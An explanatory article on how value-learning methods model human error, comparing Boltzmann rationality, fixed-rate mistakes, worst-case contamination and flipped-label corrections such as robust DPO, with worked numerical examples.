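# Random noise and worst-case contamination as models of human error in learning values from people

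## Why learning values from people needs a model of their mistakes

In artificial intelligence research, value learning means having a program work out what people want from their behaviour, such as the routes they drive, the moves they make in a game, or which of two chatbot answers they prefer. Researchers use it because many goals are hard to write down. Nobody has a good formula for a helpful answer or a clean table, though most people recognise one when they see it.

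People make mistakes, and a program that assumes every action reflects what a person wants will learn the mistakes along with the wishes. Value-learning methods therefore contain an error model, which is an assumption about how probable each action or choice is, given what the person values. Most error models in use treat mistakes as random noise. Robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data are bad, instead allows a fraction of the data to be anything, including data chosen to mislead the learner.

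### Seventy people out of a hundred

Suppose 100 people read two answers to the same question, and 70 prefer answer A to answer B. How much better is A?

The count alone doesn't show whether A is better, or by how much. A may be slightly better, and people often get close calls wrong. A may be far better, and 30 people misread the question or clicked the wrong button. B may even be better, and most of the 70 believed the same appealing but false claim in A. All three explanations fit a 70–30 split, and another 10,000 votes would make the percentage more precise without showing which explanation is right.

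Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies one version of this ambiguity. Votes can split almost evenly because two answers are close in value, or because the difference is large but hard to spot, like a subtle error in a fluent reply. In Xing's model, the odds of a vote depend on the true difference in value multiplied by the voter's attention, plus a default leaning (towards a familiar format, say). Xing proves that vote rates alone are not enough to separate value, attention and default. So a 70–30 split could come from a small difference that voters examined closely or a large one that they barely noticed.

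An error model addresses this by relating the vote share to the difference in value, though how much a learner can then infer depends on the model. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out what a learner could recover from unlimited comparisons. If people never erred, the learner could tell only which option is better. If people err according to Boltzmann rationality, a model in which mistakes become rarer as the difference in value grows, the learner can also infer how much better it is from how often people err. Noisy votes of this kind are therefore more informative than perfect ones. The paper adds that many other kinds of noise lack this property. A learner's estimate of the gap between A and B therefore depends partly on its assumption about noise.

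The 30 dissenters may also have made no mistake. If everyone shared the same values and never erred, the vote would be unanimous unless they valued the options equally, so a split shows only that people's values differ, some of them erred, or both. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose maker asks customers if they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and say no. The poorer minority says yes, and both groups are right about their own needs. A program that assumes all customers share one set of values will treat the minority's votes as noise.

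Annotators often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs of chatbot responses with four annotators per pair, and found diverging preferences on about 39% of the pairs. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that the usual training method assumes that each person has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers recovers the true signal when people disagree. Error models describe how someone with a definite preference can fail to act on it, so they help little when the person never had a preference.

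### From behaviour to a reward function

A reward function assigns a number, r, to each outcome or action, with higher numbers for what the person values more. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap. Only gaps matter for comparisons, because adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). The unit is also arbitrary. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, a change in the scale of the reward can be undetectable if the scale of the noise changes to match. For example, doubling every reward and halving the person's sensitivity to reward produces the same choices.

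A policy is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in situation s. A demonstration records a sequence of situations and the action a person took in each. A pairwise comparison records only which of two options the person preferred.

Researchers mostly fit models to such records by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the recorded data most probable. In the example of the 100 votes, if each person independently picks A with probability p, the recorded votes have probability p⁷⁰(1 − p)³⁰, which is largest at p = 0.7. The learner then uses the error model to convert 0.7 into a reward gap, which is the first step that involves values.

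Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function that best explains a set of demonstrations. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is its largest published use. Google Maps researchers estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Reward modelling instead fits a reward function to pairwise comparisons. It is the middle stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), after which developers train a chatbot to produce outputs that the fitted reward function scores highly. Behaviour cloning fits a policy directly to the recorded actions, without estimating values or assuming that the actions were good.

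Cloning avoids the need for a model of human mistakes if the goal is a machine that acts like the person, mistakes included. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the usual reasons for also wanting a reward function: the machine may need to outperform people, work in new environments, or be interpretable. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, emphasize new environments. When the layout or physics differs from the recorded case, a program can use a reward function to work out new actions, whereas a copied policy may no longer be suitable.

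An error model matters most when a system is meant to outperform the people it learns from. The AI researcher Christiano argues this in an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. A more accurate model is usually better, but a perfectly accurate model of a person's behaviour only produces a perfect mimic. To do better than the person, the system has to separate the behaviour worth keeping from the behaviour to discard. The error model makes that separation, which is why Christiano calls it "the main affair". For example, suppose a program watches a club chess player lose a queen to a simple trap. A clone learns to fall into the same trap, whereas a learner with a sensible error model infers that the player wanted to win and made a mistake, so it can look for a better move.

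Without further assumptions, the program can't learn the error model from the same behaviour it uses to learn values, as Armstrong and Mindermann prove. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's values into actions, with all its biases. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can output the observed policy regardless of the reward. For example, someone who eats breakfast every day may love breakfast and act sensibly, or may hate it and do the opposite of what they want every morning. Watching them eat more breakfasts would not show which explanation is right.

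Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation also fails, because reversing both the values and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Their result applies to a learner with no assumptions about rationality, so it does not show that all assumptions are equally good. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) identify two assumptions that avoid the obvious failure: that the person is close to optimal, or that the learner already knows what the person wants in some tasks. Both are claims about people that the learner has to assume from the start.

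### Slips, biases and deliberate deception

Steinhardt and Evans, in the same Alignment Forum series as Christiano, describe someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. This person may have picked up the wrong pill, wrongly believe that the drug works, or want it for its side effects. Each explanation leads to a different conclusion about what the person values, and only the first two involve a mistake.

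Picking up the wrong pill is a random error. It doesn't favor any particular wrong pill, and the person picks the right one on most evenings, so observing more evenings makes the intended choice easier to identify.

The false belief is a systematic bias, so it produces the same wrong action every evening for as long as it lasts. Observing the person on more evenings would only make a naive learner more confident that the person likes the drug. Shah and colleagues give a more everyday example. A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. Anyone familiar with students would guess that the student underestimated the time needed. A learner that allows only for random noise has no grounds to prefer that explanation to the opposite one, that the student overestimated the time and wanted to finish even later.

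An adversarial error is one that someone chooses for its effect on the learner, as when a restaurant owner leaves one-star reviews for a competitor. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that standard preference learning gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences, because a strategic answer can move the fitted model further toward what they want than an honest one. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) note in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* that whoever records a demonstration can also corrupt it, by accident or on purpose, even when the expert performed perfectly.

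A learner can have trouble telling shared bias from deliberate deception, because five annotators in a hundred who share a strong bias produce much the same data as five who have agreed to lie. This makes worst-case models interesting even where nobody has a motive to deceive.

### Observed behaviour as a mixture

One formula organises much of the subject:

observed behaviour = (1 − ε)P + εQ

Here P is the distribution of choices that the assumed model predicts, Q is the distribution of everything else, and ε is the share of the data that comes from Q. In *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019), each observation comes from P with probability 1 − ε and from Q otherwise.

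Unless the learner assumes something about ε and Q, the formula fits any behaviour, because ε can be 1 and Q can be whatever people did. For a given P, it also fits with any ε large enough that (1 − ε)P is no greater than the observed frequency of each choice. If P always gives A, the 70–30 vote fits ε = 0.3 with all errors landing on B, and it also fits ε = 0.6 with errors split evenly between A and B.

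Epsilon-greedy choice is a strong assumption about Q. The person takes the best action except with a fixed probability, η, when they pick at random, so Q is known and only the error rate has to be estimated. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar but more flexible model. It treats each demonstrator's policy over a finite set of actions as a mixture of the optimal policy and a uniform distribution over all actions. The weight on the optimal policy can vary with the person and the situation, since someone may be good at washing dishes but bad at vacuuming. The method beat its competitors in 21 of 23 settings, which suggests that a uniform Q, though crude, can be good enough to help.

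Huber contamination, which the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964, uses the same formula but lets Q be any distribution. The bad data may be coin flips, a common bias or coordinated lies, and the learner does not need to know which. The damage is still limited because, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) explains, Huber took ε to be a known constant, and his adversary can add bad data to the source but cannot remove good data. Replacement contamination, a harsher variant, lets the adversary do both.

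If Q can be anything, ε needs an upper limit. When half the data is arbitrary, that half can look as if it came from a perfectly competent person with the opposite values, and the learner cannot tell which half to believe. Liu, Tang and colleagues therefore require ε to be below 0.5. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020) likewise assumes that the expert supplied more than half the data.

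We can know something about Q without knowing Q itself. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that Q is an unknown suboptimal policy that all demonstrators share, in proportions that differ from one demonstrator to the next. Those differences let the method separate good actions from bad even when most actions are bad. In one test, only 5–15% of each demonstrator's actions came from the optimal policy, and the method still performed about as well as methods trained on the optimal actions alone. It needs at least one query to an expert to identify which of the two policies is the good one. Because it assumes a shared Q, it does not cover demonstrators who each go wrong in their own way.

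Boltzmann rationality generates right and wrong choices from a single rule, with no bad share or separate source of errors. The probability of an option is proportional to exp(β × its value), where β sets how strongly choices depend on value. With β = 1 and two options, a person picks the worse one about 47% of the time when the reward gap is 0.1, and about 5% of the time when it is 3. Any single comparison still fits the mixture formula, but if Q is fixed, ε has to change with the gap. A Boltzmann-rational diner often orders the second-best soup but almost never drinks the bleach, whereas an epsilon-greedy diner who makes an error is equally likely to do either.

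## Boltzmann rationality, in which costly mistakes are rare

The full Boltzmann formula for the probability that a person picks option o is

P(o) = exp(β r(o)) / Σ exp(β r(o′)),

where the sum covers everything on offer. Suppose the diner's favourite soup has a reward of 2, the second-best soup 1.5, and the bleach −10. With β = 1, the diner orders the favourite about 62% of the time and the second-best about 38%, and drinks the bleach about once in 260,000 meals. At β = 4 the favourite's share rises to 88%. At β = 0 all three are equally likely.

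### Two routes to the same formula

Boltzmann rationality is based on the choice axiom, which the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959. The axiom implies that each option has a positive number, its desirability, and that people choose it with probability equal to its share of the total desirability. The odds between two options therefore don't depend on what else is available. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) describes the remaining step, making desirability an exponential function of reward. According to a tribute in Decision Science News, Luce never presented the axiom as the correct theory of choice. He wanted a simple theory with testable consequences, and deliberately left out the similarity between options.

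Economists derived the formula from random utility, the idea that a person scores each option by its value plus a random term and chooses the option with the highest score. If the random terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with spread proportional to 1/β, the choice probabilities are exactly those given by the Boltzmann formula. Economists call this model multinomial logit. The economist Daniel McFadden, writing in ACCESS Magazine, credits Thurstone, Marschak and Luce with the ideas behind it.

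McFadden's random term stands for differences in taste. For example, a commuter who takes the slower bus may prefer the bus. Value-learning researchers usually interpret the same term as error, but this is an added assumption that doesn't follow from the mathematics.

### From votes to a reward gap

With only two options, the formula reduces to a logistic function of the reward gap:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[r(A) − r(B)])).

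Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that it is also the usual error model in RLHF, where β is normally a fixed constant.

Solving for the gap gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)) / β. For the 70–30 vote with β = 1, the gap is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Other vote shares convert as follows.

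| Share preferring A | Reward gap if β = 1 |
|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 |
| 100% | no finite value |

With 100 votes, the 95% interval around the estimated gap of 0.85 runs from about 0.42 to 1.27. With 10,000 votes at the same split, it narrows to between 0.80 and 0.89. Both intervals assume the error model is correct. When nobody dissents, as in the last row of the table, a larger gap always fits slightly better, so the estimate grows without limit unless the learner penalises large rewards or starts from a prior belief about them.

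### Whole sequences of actions

A demonstration contains many choices, and earlier ones affect which later ones are possible. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by treating a whole path as a single option. They described each path by its feature counts f, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns, and assumed that its reward is a weighted sum of them, θ·f. The probability of a path is then

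P(path) = exp(θ·f) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) adds up exp(θ·f) over all possible paths. There is no separate β, because the weights absorb it.

They derived the exponential by first requiring the model's average feature counts to match those in the demonstrations. Many distributions over paths satisfy that requirement, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one, reasoning that any other would express preferences that the feature counts don't imply. That distribution has the exponential form. It is a cautious choice for a learner who knows only the averages, but the derivation doesn't rely on a theory of how people choose, so it isn't evidence that people behave this way.

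Fitting the weights means following the gradient of the log-likelihood, which is the observed feature counts minus the counts that the current weights predict. If the drivers covered more interstate miles than predicted, the weight on interstate miles goes up, and the process stops when the counts match. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still builds on this likelihood and gradient, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) teaches the method.

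Ziebart's team tested the model on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The road map had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route. The model was given the start and end of trips it had not seen, and the route it predicted as most likely shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. Predicting the fastest route scored 72.4%. A model that applied the Boltzmann formula separately at each junction scored 77.3%, so most of the gain over the fastest route came from learning the drivers' preferences, and only a little from modelling whole paths.

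The junction-by-junction version gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β Q\*), where Q\* is the total reward from taking that action and then acting perfectly. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. The junction model gives each road a 50% chance at both junctions, so the route that branches off early gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. In this model, the best route may not be the most probable one.

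A later version also works one action at a time but avoids this problem by changing how the driver values a junction. It replaces the value of the best onward route with (1/β) ln Σ exp(β Q), a "soft" maximum that is higher when there are several good ways to continue. When β = 1, having two equal routes adds ln 2 to the value of the shared road, which doubles the odds of taking it. The driver then takes the shared road two-thirds of the time, and each of the three routes again gets a third. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* uses "Boltzmann-rational" only for the version with perfect future play and calls the soft version the maximal causal entropy policy. Other papers use "Boltzmann" for both.

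The word "causal" matters when outcomes are partly random, as on an icy road. The 2008 method handled such cases with an approximation that assumed the randomness had little effect on behaviour. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) expresses the resulting model as the chance of each path under the environment's dynamics multiplied by the exponential of its reward. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows that the entropy of a whole path includes the randomness of the road as well as that of the driver, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the driver's actions, given what the driver knows at the time. The two methods agree when outcomes are certain.

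### What the assumption buys

If a learner assumes that people choose perfectly, one wrong turn by a driver has probability zero under the driver's true reward function, so the learner rules that function out. It doesn't rule out a reward function that is zero everywhere, because that function makes every route optimal. Gleave and Toyer point out that the entropy-based model gives some probability to any demonstration, so the learner can treat the wrong turn as a random mistake.

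The larger benefit is the extra information in noisy votes. Suppose 70% of voters prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C. A ranking gives only the order of the three. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model also gives gaps in value of 0.85 between A and B and 2.20 between B and C. The learner can conclude that a guaranteed B is better than a coin flip between A and C, because the possible loss is larger than the possible gain. The model also predicts the result of a vote that hasn't been held. The odds of A over C should be 7/3 × 9, or 21 to 1, which is a vote share of about 95%. If the real share were 75%, the model would be wrong about these voters.

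Unlimited data would reveal people's exact choice probabilities. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that if people see everything relevant and β is known, these probabilities determine the total reward of every sequence of events, up to an added constant. That is enough to determine the best policy. For demonstrations, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that unlimited data and a known β determine the reward function except for two kinds of change. One is potential shaping, which in its simplest form adds reward when the person enters a situation and subtracts the same amount when they leave. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Neither changes which policy is best in the environment where the demonstrations were given.

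The model is also convenient to fit. When reward is a weighted sum of features, the loss from a vote for A over B is

ln(1 + exp(−β θ·(f_A − f_B))).

This is a smooth, convex function of the weights, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The path model of Ziebart and colleagues has the same property when outcomes are certain. RLHF usually computes rewards with a neural network, which makes the function non-convex but keeps it smooth enough for gradient descent.

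### Why β and the scale of reward are tied together

The unit of reward is arbitrary because only the product of β and reward appears in the formula. Heiss notes that random-utility models in general have this problem. Bierlaire writes in *Derivation of the logit model* that it is common to set the scale parameter to 1 and estimate everything else relative to it, but warns that the parameter still exists, which matters when someone applies the fitted model in a specific context.

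The convention of setting β = 1 is harmless when the learner only wants the best action for one person, because doubling every reward leaves the best action unchanged. It can mislead a learner that compares people. Suppose one annotator prefers A to B 90% of the time and another does so 70% of the time. With β = 1 for both, the first appears to care 2.6 times as much. But they might care equally, and the first might just choose more consistently, with a β 2.6 times as high. A learner that adds up their rewards would then give the more consistent annotator more influence, because it treats consistency as strength of preference.

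Separating the two requires outside information. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) get it from a calibration phase, in which they tell people which reward to pursue, record their choices, and find the β that makes those choices most probable. This assumes that people can adopt a reward on request and pursue it as reliably as their own goals. Collecting two kinds of feedback about the same reward, such as demonstrations and comparisons, also helps a little, because the learner can estimate how much more reliable one is than the other, though not the absolute value of either β.

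### The price of one blunder

Large mistakes are very improbable in the Boltzmann model, so when one happens it has a large effect on the inferred reward function. With β = 1, the probability of choosing the worse of two options when their rewards differ by 10 is about 1 in 22,000, which lowers the log-likelihood by about 10 nats. This penalty grows without limit as the gap or β increases, and doubling either one raises it to about 20 nats. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

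To see the effect of 10 nats, suppose a learner is comparing the true hypothesis, that the gap is 10, with the hypothesis that the person is indifferent. Each correct choice provides only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, of evidence against indifference. After one blunder, the person has to make 14 correct choices before the true hypothesis is ahead again.

Slips such as misclicks make this worse because they don't become rarer as the stakes rise. Suppose the true gap between a safe answer and a dangerous one is 10, and annotators click the wrong button 1% of the time. The safe answer gets about 99% of the votes, and the fitted gap is about 4.6. Collecting more votes wouldn't correct this estimate, and doubling the true gap to 20 wouldn't change it, since the misclicks alone set the vote share. The learner would underestimate how bad the dangerous answer is and, if the reward function has one weight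 for danger, how bad other dangerous answers are too.

One vote can pull only so hard on the estimate during fitting, because the slope of the loss with respect to the gap never exceeds β. A mistake across a gap of 100 therefore pulls about as hard as one across a gap of 10. The total loss has no cap, which does the most damage when a learner compares whole reward functions, as Bayesian methods do.

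### Too many similar options

Luce's fixed odds between options also make the Boltzmann model overcount similar options. Bobu and colleagues describe a robot predicting whether someone will pass an obstacle on the left or the right, with one equally good path on each side. The model gives each path 50%. If the right side has two more paths that hardly differ from the first, the model counts them as new alternatives, and the probability of going left falls to 25%, although the person's real decision has barely changed.

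This doesn't arise when a person compares two answers, because there are no other options. It is hard to avoid with physical movement, because any path has countless variants that differ by a millimetre, and some regions contain many more of them than others. The effect also distorts what a robot learns from demonstrations. It learns too little from a demonstration in a crowded region, because the many good alternatives make it look like weak evidence, and too much from one in a sparse region, such as a narrow gap between obstacles, where there are few alternatives.

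Their repair, LESS, divides each path's exponentiated reward by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

p(path) ∝ exp(R(path)) / ∫ s(path, path′) dpath′.

Here s measures how similar two paths' features are. It is highest for identical paths and falls along a bell curve as the features become less similar. The method sets the curve's width from the data. Three nearly identical paths each have a crowding score of about three, so together they count as roughly one option.

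The team tested the idea with 80 people recruited online, excluding three who failed an attention check. One group saw a single good path on each side of an obstacle, and 47.5% of them chose the left one. The other group saw one good path on the left and three similar ones on the right. Based on the first group's preferences, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. In fact, 41% did, which was statistically significantly different from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. This is good evidence against the Boltzmann prediction, but with only 37 people in the second group, it is weaker evidence that LESS is right. The extra paths may have drawn a few people to the right. Participants also favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted.

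In simulations, the robot inferred rewards best when its model of human choice matched the one that had generated the demonstrations, whichever model that was. The researchers then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example while keeping it away from a laptop. The arm could take too many paths to list, so the robot compared each demonstration with a random sample of them. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent conclusions than the Boltzmann model across different samples of up to 100 paths, but this advantage disappeared at 300. When the robot pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model gave more consistent conclusions. The researchers suspect that a few demonstrations from sparse regions dominated the Boltzmann model's conclusions, and they could not tell whether those conclusions were also more accurate.

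### One β for everyone and everything

A single β implies that people are equally reliable in every task and situation. Horter and colleagues list earlier work in which β varies with the annotator's expertise, the type of feedback or the difficulty of the question. Their own method lowers β for comparisons that look biased.

The benefit of fitting β depends on the type of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues had seven people teach a simulated robot to cross a grid. The people gave demonstrations, using controls made deliberately slippery, and also compared pairs of paths. Fitting a separate β to the demonstrations gave better results than the default of 1, but fitting one to the comparisons made little difference because people answered them almost perfectly. In simulations, β also affected which type of feedback was worth requesting. Demonstrations were the most informative when the person was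 highly rational, while comparisons were better when the person was erratic.

Reliability can also change within a task. A driver may choose well on a familiar road and badly at a confusing roundabout. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant with a function β(s) of the situation s, so that a path's probability is proportional to exp(Σ β(s) r(s)), summed over the situations it passes through. Situations with low β(s) have little effect on the path's probability, so the learner infers little from what happened there. The evidence so far is limited, because Lerner recovered the correct reward and β(s) from simulated agents in a small grid world but did not run the main planned experiments, which would have used recordings of people playing the cooking game *Overcooked*.

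The scale problem also returns in a harder form, because one person's data determine only the product β(s) r(s) in each situation. A driver who seems not to care what happens at roundabouts may not care, or may care a lot and find them confusing. Lerner's solution is to observe several people who share a reward function but are unreliable in different situations, and to treat what they have in common as the reward. This fails if roundabouts confuse everyone equally, because the learner will then conclude that nobody cares what happens there.

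## Mistakes at a fixed rate, from epsilon-greedy actions to flipped labels

Epsilon-greedy choice suits slips such as misclicks, which are as likely on a vital question as on a trivial one. With probability η the person picks at random from all K actions, including the best one, and otherwise they take the best action. This gives

P(best action) = 1 − η + η/K, and P(any other action) = η/K.

With η = 0.1, a diner choosing between two soups and the bleach orders the favourite soup about 93% of the time. The other soup and the bleach get about 3% each, so the diner drinks bleach once in 30 meals. The Boltzmann diner with β = 1 drank it once in 260,000 meals.

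Other fields use the same idea under other names. In experimental economics, a tremble, or constant-error, model assumes that someone choosing between two gambles knows which one they prefer but picks the other with a fixed probability. In learning theory, random classification noise flips each training label with the same probability, regardless of the example. For preference data, this probability is the label flip rate f. With two options, a random pick is the better one half the time, so η = 0.1 corresponds to f = 0.05.

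Flipping can also be added to another error model. A voter might make a Boltzmann choice and then click the wrong button, so the record would contain both mistakes between options of similar value and slips that are equally likely however much the options differ.

### What a fixed rate can reveal

With two options and η = 0.1, a person picks the better one 95% of the time, whether the reward gap is 0.01 or 100. The vote share shows which option is better and how often people make mistakes, but not how much better the option is. If 70 of 100 voters prefer A to B, an epsilon-greedy learner infers that A is better and that η is about 0.6. It predicts that every other pair will also split about 70–30. If 90% of the same voters prefer B to C, no single η fits both results. A Boltzmann learner would fit both by inferring a larger reward gap between B and C than between A and B.

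With more than two options, the learner finds out even less from one menu. Suppose the diner orders the second-best soup on 30 evenings out of 100 and never orders the bleach. Under the Boltzmann model, this is strong evidence that bleach is much worse than either soup. Under epsilon-greedy choice, the diner should order the second-best soup and the bleach equally often, so the learner can't use the difference to rank them.

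Comparisons that involve trade-offs can recover some of the missing information. Suppose an annotator usually accepts 50 extra words in an answer to avoid one factual error, but usually refuses 200. If reward is a weighted sum of errors and words, one error is as bad as between 50 and 200 extra words. Further comparisons can narrow this range, but the overall scale of the reward remains unknown.

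### Fitting by counting disagreements

Suppose a candidate reward function disagrees with D of N recorded choices between two options. Its log-likelihood is

D ln(η/2) + (N − D) ln(1 − η/2).

With η = 0.1, each extra disagreement lowers the log-likelihood by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9 nats. The size of this penalty depends on η, but for any η between 0 and 1, the best reward function is the one with the fewest disagreements. The learner therefore doesn't need to know η in advance and can estimate it afterwards as 2D/N.

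The economist Charles Manski proposed the same procedure in 1975 under the name maximum score. Given enough variety in the comparisons, it finds the right weights as long as people choose the better option more than half the time in every comparison. Their error rate can be fixed, or it can fall as the gap in value between the options grows, as in the Boltzmann model.

But the number of disagreements is hard to minimise. If the current weights make one factual error as bad as 100 words, changing this to 101 words will probably not change any predictions. The count changes only when a prediction does, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't minimise it. With many features, finding the exact minimum is NP-hard in general. Maximum score also learns slowly. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as much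 data, compared with four times for a correctly specified logistic model.

### A limit on what one mistake costs

In the two-option case with η = 0.1, a mistake has probability 0.05 and lowers the log-likelihood by ln 20, or about 3 nats, however high the stakes. In the Boltzmann model, a mistake across a gap of 10 lowers it by about 10 nats.

The difference affects how quickly a learner recovers from one blunder. Suppose the learner is comparing the true hypothesis, that the person prefers A, with the hypothesis that they are indifferent. The blunder favors indifference by ln(0.5/0.05), or 2.3 nats, and each correct choice afterwards favors the true hypothesis by ln(0.95/0.5), or 0.64 nats. The true hypothesis is ahead again after four correct choices, whereas the Boltzmann learner with a gap of 10 needed 14.

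The limit is ln(K/η), so it rises as the number of actions K grows or the assumed error rate η falls. It is 6.2 nats with 50 possible actions and η = 0.1, and 7.6 nats with two actions and η = 0.001. A learner that assumes people almost never make mistakes therefore loses much of the protection.

### Correcting votes for a known flip rate

Now suppose that voters follow the Boltzmann model and that a fraction f of their votes are then reversed by accident. Let p be the share who really chose A and q the share that the record shows. A recorded vote for A is either a real vote for A that survived or a vote for B that flipped, so

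q = (1 − f)p + f(1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (1 − 2f).

If the observed share is 70% and f = 0.1, the clean share is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. With β = 1, the correction raises the reward gap from about 0.85 to ln 3, or about 1.10. The next table gives the results for other flip rates and for an observed share of 90%.

| Assumed f | Clean share if 70% observed | Reward gap | Clean share if 90% observed | Reward gap |
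|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.85 | 90% | 2.20 |
| 0.05 | 72% | 0.96 | 94% | 2.83 |
| 0.1 | 75% | 1.10 | 100% | no finite value |
| 0.2 | 83% | 1.61 | 117% | impossible |
| 0.3 | 100% | no finite value | 150% | impossible |

The estimated gap depends heavily on the assumed f. If the true rate is 0.1 and the learner assumes 0.2, it overestimates the gap behind the 70% vote by almost half. The ranking is the same for any assumed f below one half, because the corrected share is above 50% exactly when the observed share is. But if the true flip rate is above one half, most recorded votes are wrong, and a learner that assumes a rate below one half will get the ranking backwards. If the true rate is exactly one half, the votes are random and don't depend on people's preferences.

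A single pair isn't enough to estimate f, because a 70–30 split fits every row of the table. With several pairs, a 90% share on any one of them means that f is unlikely to be much above 0.1, and the pattern across pairs helps a little. If 70% prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, the Boltzmann model without flips predicts that 95% will prefer A to C, compared with 93% when f = 0.05. A hundred votes per pair would not be enough to tell these predictions apart.

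Large gaps are hard to measure even when f is known exactly. In the earlier example of the dangerous answer, with a gap of 10 and 1% misclicks, the safe answer gets 98.996% of the votes, and an unlimited gap would give it only 99%. The correction recovers the gap from the exact share, but the learner would need about five million votes to bring the standard error down to the difference between those two shares.

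The learner does know f when someone has chosen it, as in randomised response, a privacy technique from 1965. A random device flips each person's answer with a set probability before anyone sees it, so the recorded answer doesn't reveal for certain what the person said. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) applies this technique to preference labels. Nobody sets the rate of accidental slips, and it may also vary from one comparison to the next.

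### Robust DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a chatbot on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward function. It uses the same logistic loss as reward modelling, but calculates an answer's reward from how much more likely the chatbot has become to give that answer since training began. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) adapts this loss to flipped labels.

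Let L(A) be the ordinary loss from a vote for A, and L(B) the loss from a vote for B. They look for a corrected loss L̂ that equals the clean loss on average, over the random flips. When the voter really chose A, the record shows A with probability 1 − f and B with probability f. When the voter chose B, these probabilities are reversed. The corrected loss must therefore satisfy

(1 − f) L̂(A) + f L̂(B) = L(A)

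f L̂(A) + (1 − f) L̂(B) = L(B).

To eliminate L̂(B), multiply the top equation by 1 − f and the bottom one by f, then subtract:

L̂(A) = [(1 − f) L(A) − f L(B)] / (1 − 2f).

With f = 0.1, each recorded vote for A counts as 1.125 votes for A and minus 0.125 votes for B. Seventy votes for A and 30 for B then become 75 and 25, the same answer as before.

Label smoothing, a common alternative, adds the L(B) term that robust DPO subtracts. With f = 0.1, it turns the 70–30 vote into 66–34 and shrinks the gap to 0.66. This can stop a model from becoming overconfident, but it moves the estimate further from the clean share.

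The corrected loss can also be written in a simpler way. With β = 1, L(B) is larger than L(A) by exactly the reward gap, so

L̂(A) = L(A) − [f / (1 − 2f)] × [r(A) − r(B)].

The extra term is linear in the gap, so if reward is a weighted sum of features, the loss is still smooth and convex, unlike a count of disagreements. The term also gives every recorded vote, including the flipped ones, a constant extra pull on the estimate. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that a flipped vote therefore moves their method slightly further in the wrong direction than it moves ordinary DPO. The method is still robust to flips on average because correct votes outnumber flipped ones and get the same extra pull. However, if 95% of votes favour A when the learner has set f to 0.1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the estimate has no finite value.

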